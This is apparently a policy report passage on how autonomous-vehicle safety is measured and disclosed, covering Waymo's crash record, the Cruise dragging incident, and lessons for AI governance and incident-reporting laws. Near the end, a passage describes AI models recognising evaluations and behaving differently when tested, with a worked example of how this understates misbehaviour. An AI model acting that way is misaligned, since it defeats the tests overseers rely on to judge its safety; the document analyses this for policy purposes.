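In 2020 the most persuasive evidence in the survey did not yet exist, because no company had driven enough miles without a human driver. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58.

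For the human baseline, Waymo's researchers used crash records from the counties where its cars operate, excluded freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Fraade-Blanar, who helped identify the shortage of local data in 2020, later helped address it by co-writing the paper that set out these benchmarks. The comparison still can't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but insurance data suggest that this explains little of the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars generated 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

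An outside study found a similar result for injuries. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They judged which of Waymo's crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

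The human-driver threshold has become usable in practice for injuries, at least for one company on city streets, but not for deaths. Waymo's total at the end of June was 3.7 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed that mark soon afterwards. But the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes.

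In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that Waymo was not being blamed. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through that month and considers their causes unproven.

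Kalra and Paddock's human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so one can't simply drop these crashes from the comparison. One also can't attribute the San Francisco death entirely to Waymo, because six other vehicles were in the collision. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles. A count of three is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the fleet could be far safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

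The crash record also combines many versions of the software, which is one reason Waymo doesn't use it to decide whether a new release is safe enough. The company relies on its safety case for that, with approval criteria for each release, and uses the crash record later to check whether the process works. This is close to the combination Blumenthal's team recommended, although the company sets the criteria and makes the decision.

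### When a better average is not enough

Koopman and Widen accept that AVs should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough. They imagine two fleets that few people would call acceptably safe. One halves road deaths, but its victims are all children getting on or off school buses. The other cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an AV rolled through a stop sign.

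The argument is partly about who bears the risk. A fleet might protect its passengers while endangering pedestrians, who never agreed to that trade-off. The argument is also about negligence. Courts do not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, even if that driver had been careful for 40 years. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide," and they think the same should apply to a computer.

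Waymo's figures show no general shift of risk to people outside cars. Its injury crashes were 93% below the human benchmark for pedestrians and 86% below for cyclists. The reduction for pedestrians was larger than for injury crashes overall. The company also counts crashes regardless of fault, as Koopman and Widen recommend. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in front-to-rear collisions, which may be partly because the cars' braking surprises the drivers behind.

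School buses are a more awkward case. Officials in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes of stopped buses by Waymo vehicles as of November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, though a defender of the company told the station that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later described another pass, on 12 January 2026, which happened after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, but there was no crash, so the event does not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

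The three-part approach could catch this sort of problem in several ways. Infraction counts and measures of roadmanship would include an illegal pass that harmed nobody. A safety case could include a separate claim about school buses, with its own evidence, and a regulator could set a separate threshold for it. The recall also shows that American regulation can address a specific dangerous behaviour even when a fleet's average safety record is good.

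The approach has no rule for resolving conflicts among the three kinds of assessment. Blumenthal described them as complementary, which leaves open whether an excellent crash rate can make up for a bad record near school buses. Koopman argues that it cannot. He proposes a set of separate requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group and no unjustified traffic violations, and considers an AV that fails any of them unacceptable, however well it does on the rest.

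On communication, Blumenthal recommended simple, data-driven statements from trusted sources and thought AV benefits deserved promotion alongside discussion of the risks. Koopman, by contrast, expects a picture of one injured child to overwhelm any such statistic. The survey can't resolve this disagreement because it compared crash rates with official positions and personal recommendations, and none of its eight sources was a news report of a particular crash.

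But Koopman's requirements would be hard to enforce by counting injuries. If a regulator tests 20 groups of road users at 95% confidence, on average one will appear to be at greater risk by chance, even if the AVs are exactly as safe as human drivers for every group. For a group as small as children boarding school buses, injuries are so rare that a fleet could drive for years without enough of them to estimate a rate. The regulator would have to rely instead on how often the AVs illegally pass school buses and on the company's safety case.

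## 2020 to 2026: sharing evidence and applying the lessons to AI

Most of the evidence that an AV fleet meets any threshold a regulator sets belongs to the company seeking approval. In slides from January 2021, Blumenthal called this an "asymmetric information context", in which developers know the most. She and Fraade-Blanar had examined its causes in summer 2020 in their essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, a policy magazine. More than 40 companies were then developing AVs, with no agreed way to measure safety.

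### Why companies keep safety data private

A company spends heavily on its safety tests, and publishing them would help its rivals. Publishing bad results is even riskier. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar thought evidence of failures could end a product line or even a company. They also saw a danger in using competition to encourage safety, because a company that competes on safety will treat its tests as trade secrets. But they thought companies could share what they knew about safety and still compete.

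The US Department of Transportation encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. In theirs, Nvidia stressed its command of both hardware and software, Waymo stressed the links between its simulations and road tests, and Uber stressed its responses to the department's list of safety topics. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar observed that the assessments emphasized the positive, as one would expect. Readers could not tell from them which company's cars were safest. The NTSB, which investigates crashes, wanted the department to require assessments from every developer.

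In a statement to the Senate published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), a witness described AV engineers who talk openly about what went wrong and what is uncertain. The witness wished that companies showed more of this humility.

### Common measures and shared case studies

Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar wanted companies, government and other groups to agree on measures that favoured no company's technology. They also wanted companies to describe their operational design domains (ODDs) in a common form. If one company defines its ODD by distance from a depot and another by weather and road type, an outsider can't tell whether their crash rates come from similar driving. The essay suggested that states and cities could make a common description a condition of testing.

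They also discussed a driving test that California PATH, a transport research organisation, had proposed in 2016 at the California DMV's request. The manufacturer would submit a plan stating where the car would operate and what it needed to be able to do. An outside tester would then choose scenarios for the car to perform on a track and, if it did well, on public roads. Letting an outsider choose the scenarios makes it harder for the developer to prepare the car only for the test.

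The two researchers thought a common framework for measuring safety was essential. But crashes were so rare that data on them had limited use, so they also proposed that companies report the circumstances of each crash, to regulators and to one another, as a case study. A single crash can reveal a way of failing even though it is almost useless for estimating a rate. For example, a car might drive on because its sensors can't see a person trapped underneath. Given the sequence of events, other developers can recreate it in simulation and find out whether their own cars would do the same, without needing to know how many miles the fleet has driven.

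The essay also suggested copying aviation's system of voluntary reporting without punishment. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so people don't have to report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. The protection from punishment does not cover accidents or crimes.

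This would be harder to arrange for AVs, because a driverless car has no pilot to report a close call. The reports would have to come from the companies or from their engineers and remote assistants, who may fear their employer more than the regulator.

### When disclosure is costly

Voluntary sharing is likely to fail if each company bears the cost of its own disclosures while its rivals get the benefit. Suppose five companies each have one embarrassing incident. Publishing the details costs a company 3 units in lawsuits and lost business, and saves each of the other four 1 unit by helping them avoid the same mistake. If all five publish, each gains 4 and loses 3, so all are better off than if none did. But a company that stays silent while the others publish gains 4 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, each company is 3 units better off staying silent, so none has a reason to publish.

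Sanction-free reporting reduces what companies risk by disclosing failures. Companies may also benefit from their own disclosures, since a rival's crash can damage the whole industry. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar saw an "emerging sense of shared fate" among developers and hoped it would encourage cooperation. Waymo had released a dataset and a guide to handling its cars after a crash, and Uber had published an outline of its safety case. None of these disclosures would have hurt the company much, though, so they are weak evidence that companies would volunteer their failures.

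The federal government made crash reporting compulsory in June 2021, through NHTSA's Standing General Order. Aleksandar Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) that the order covers crashes but not near misses, sensor failures or system shutdowns. Companies publish only limited accounts of their crashes, and Tesla's summaries in the federal database are redacted. Bauranov adds that a company willing to share more has no confidential system for doing so.

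Even a compulsory report depends on the company's honesty. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The software did not detect her under the car and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise's crash report omitted the dragging. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut it down. Other companies could conclude that concealment is dangerous, but also that one bad incident may end a company, which would make them more afraid to disclose.

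### Do robotaxi companies repeat each other's mistakes?

Bauranov argues that the industry failed to learn from this crash. Eight months later, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over with the barrier still attached, scraping five parked vehicles before it stopped. In both cases the car kept moving after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Bauranov reports that federal records contain more examples involving cyclists, pedestrians and pets, and that passengers have repeatedly opened robotaxi doors into traffic.

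He contrasts this with the response to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disabled the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the plane in a stall. Aviation authorities then required stall training for airline pilots worldwide, Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions.

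These examples make a good case for sharing, but they don't show how much it would help. Bauranov gives no rates, and a company whose fleet drives hundreds of millions of miles will repeat some mistakes even if it learns quickly. Whether two events count as the same mistake also depends on how broadly one defines it, so his proposed goal of "zero repeats" would be easy to meet with narrow categories and impossible with broad ones. Sharing information with competitors would not have prevented Waymo's illegal passes of school buses, which were repeated failures within a single company. Bauranov counts more than 20 in the last school year, and at least one came after the recall.

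Bauranov's remedies go further than the 2020 essay's. He wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives to every operator when one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour. The agency can now order a recall of vehicles that share a design. That works for a faulty ignition switch, but it does not require competitors to check their own software. Under a directive, each company would have to test for the problem, correct it if necessary and prove by a deadline that it had done so. NHTSA would define the unsafe behaviour and let each company decide how to fix it, as the FAA does with airlines.

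He expects coordination to be easy because there are so few operators. But Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, so it would supply most of the case studies and its smaller rivals would get most of the benefit. Waymo would have little reason to volunteer, which favours a compulsory system. NHTSA would also need staff to run that system, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

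### Machine learning and the problem of explanation

Blumenthal was the sole author of a 2021 position paper on the lessons of AV safety, written for a workshop on computer safety. She treated AI as both a help and a hindrance. Machine learning may improve a car's driving, but she and Fraade-Blanar had already pointed out that this is harder to demonstrate to outsiders than a change in conventional engineering. She also noted that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

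The earlier worry was that developers could game disengagement counts. The position paper adds that they could also game driving tests if they know the scenarios in advance, which supports PATH's idea of having an outsider choose the scenarios.

Blumenthal suggested that the law might not need technical detail in explanations of an AI system's decisions. After the Cruise crash, for example, a court would want to know whether the software had detected a person under the car and why it moved the car, and a list of the network's internal numbers would not help. Drawing on work by the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, she noted that to provide such explanations, developers must decide beforehand which human concepts the system should be able to report, train it on examples of them, and store data from each decision so that investigators can reconstruct it later.

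Anton Kuznietsov and colleagues have since worked on the technical side. Their framework, described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, would separately explain how a car perceives its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. This could help an investigator find the stage where a failure began. According to its abstract, Blumenthal's paper closes by speculating about "a special new role for AI", but the abstract doesn't identify the role.

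### Attackers and premature standards

Blumenthal's articles for the Carnegie Endowment complicate the case for sharing and common measures. *Computers on Wheels* (2022), which she wrote with Raluca Csernatoni, concerns cyberattacks on AVs. An attacker might take control of a car, or alter a street sign slightly so that the car's vision system misreads it. Because attackers adapt to defences and look for weaknesses that past driving did not expose, a long record without attacks is weaker evidence than a long record without crashes. Sharing incidents also becomes riskier, since a detailed report of a vulnerability could help someone exploit it before every company has fixed it.

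Blumenthal and Csernatoni thought outsiders who can't understand how an AV makes its decisions should be able to examine process evidence, including signs of the developer's safety culture. But people inside the company are best placed to see this evidence, and the two acknowledged that there was no agreement on which outsiders should have access to it. The United States relies on self-certification, whereas European and Asian countries prefer "type approval", which involves more official oversight before sale.

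In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) warned against standardising too early. They thought the Chinese government's plan to force manufacturers to modernise by setting demanding technical standards could lock companies into technologies that soon became outdated, and that competing standards had served Western companies well in fast-changing fields. They also gave little weight to China's target of aligning 85% of its standards with international ones, because officials could easily manipulate what counted as "international" and "aligned".

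The same reasoning applies to the common measures Blumenthal wanted for AVs. If regulators had standardised disengagement counts nationally in 2018, every company would have had to optimise a poor measure. She seems to have known about this problem. In an abstract for a workshop held by IFIP (2021), an international federation of computing societies, she wrote that none of the ways of assessing AV safety is stable. Neither the abstract nor the essay gives a rule for deciding when a measure is mature enough to standardise.

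### Blumenthal's record on AI beyond vehicles

Blumenthal has published little about general-purpose AI, and her other known contributions reveal few of her own views. She moderated a March 2023 panel on AI's future, summarised in the OECD's *AI Foresight* (2023), but the summary attributes no opinions to her. One speaker, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, predicted that language models would have fewer flaws as they advanced, but that people would become less able to find those that remained. AV researchers face a similar difficulty when crashes become rare.

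She also peer-reviewed *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report on what AI policy could learn from older technologies. Vermeer thought that light governance like the internet's might suit low-risk AI, and that accessible but very dangerous AI might need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. According to his acknowledgments, these conclusions are his alone. Biographies of Blumenthal from the Quello Center and other institutions list her advisory roles but do not describe her position on AI regulation.

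### Parallels with AI governance in 2026

Any application of Blumenthal's AV work to today's AI models is therefore an inference. The closest parallel is that AI companies, like AV developers, know far more about their systems than outsiders do. Some AI companies have begun to let outside organisations test their models before release.

This partly answers the question of who gets access, which Blumenthal and Csernatoni left open. But testing a model reveals little about how the company built it, and an evaluator would need access to staff and internal records to notice signs of a poor safety culture. If access is voluntary, the firms with the most to hide can refuse it.

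Gaming of tests is a more serious problem for AI than for AVs. An AV developer can tune a car for a known test, but an AI model may itself detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Some models have written during evaluations that they suspected a test.

A model may act normally even in a situation it treats as a likely test, but if it behaves differently, the effect on the measured results could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as likely tests. If it recognises 90% of evaluations as tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, which is ten times too low. Having an outsider choose the scenarios, as PATH proposed, would not solve this, because the model could recognise a test without knowing the scenarios in advance.

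Laws on AI incidents resemble the AV crash rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The California law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so, like the federal crash order, it leaves out most near misses. It also provides for the state to publish anonymised summaries that combine many incidents. These summaries protect companies, but other developers would need the details of a particular failure to check their own models for it.

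### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A regulator can ask how a Level 4 car performs within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, it is designed for. A general-purpose model has no such boundary and might write software, discuss a medical symptom and draft a contract within an hour. It also has no unit of use comparable to a mile driven, since one conversation may produce a short poem and another a week's worth of engineering.

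The human baseline is also missing. A model's medical advice could be compared with a doctor's, with a web search or with no advice at all, and each comparison might give a different answer. Blumenthal's scheme fits better when an organisation uses a model for one task. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes can define the conditions of use and compare the model's errors with those of the staff.

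Data can accumulate faster for AI than for cars, which makes common failures easier to measure. But by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, a billion conversations without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per conversation is below about three in a billion. Even this bound holds only if future users resemble past ones, which won't be true of attackers.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that templates for governing other dangerous technologies fit AI poorly because it progresses rapidly, has a wide range of uses and spreads easily. It also finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use, so people debating it talk past one another. This confusion is not unique to AI. In 2020, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar complained that there was no standard definition of safety for AVs either.

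R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* draws a nearly opposite lesson from AVs. It argues that two failed bills could have brought AVs to more places sooner and saved many lives, and that caution about AI may do similar harm. Delay is harmful if the technology turns out to be safer. But when Congress debated AV legislation in the late 2010s, no driverless fleet had a record that could show this. The Senate witness whose statement Stanford CIS published also disputes blaming road deaths on the delay, pointing out that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that AVs don't explain the difference.

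### Policy that produces evidence

A regulator who waits for proof of harm may wait indefinitely if companies control the evidence and have reasons not to collect or release it. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) respond in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policy should both follow evidence and cause companies and researchers to produce it. Eight of the 20 authors had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom a few months before the state enacted SB 53.

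Blumenthal's work supports a similar approach but relies more on cooperation. In a 2020 essay, she and Fraade-Blanar asked industry to move voluntarily towards common measures and shared case studies, with encouragement from government. That made sense when nobody knew which measures were any good and companies had the expertise to find out. The Cruise case suggests that a voluntary approach is less convincing for information that could ruin the company that discloses it.

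A law that requires companies to produce evidence can require the wrong evidence. California made companies report disengagements for more than a decade, then dropped the measure because it revealed so little about safety. Legislators who require evidence about AI also have to decide what companies should measure, and they could make the same mistake.
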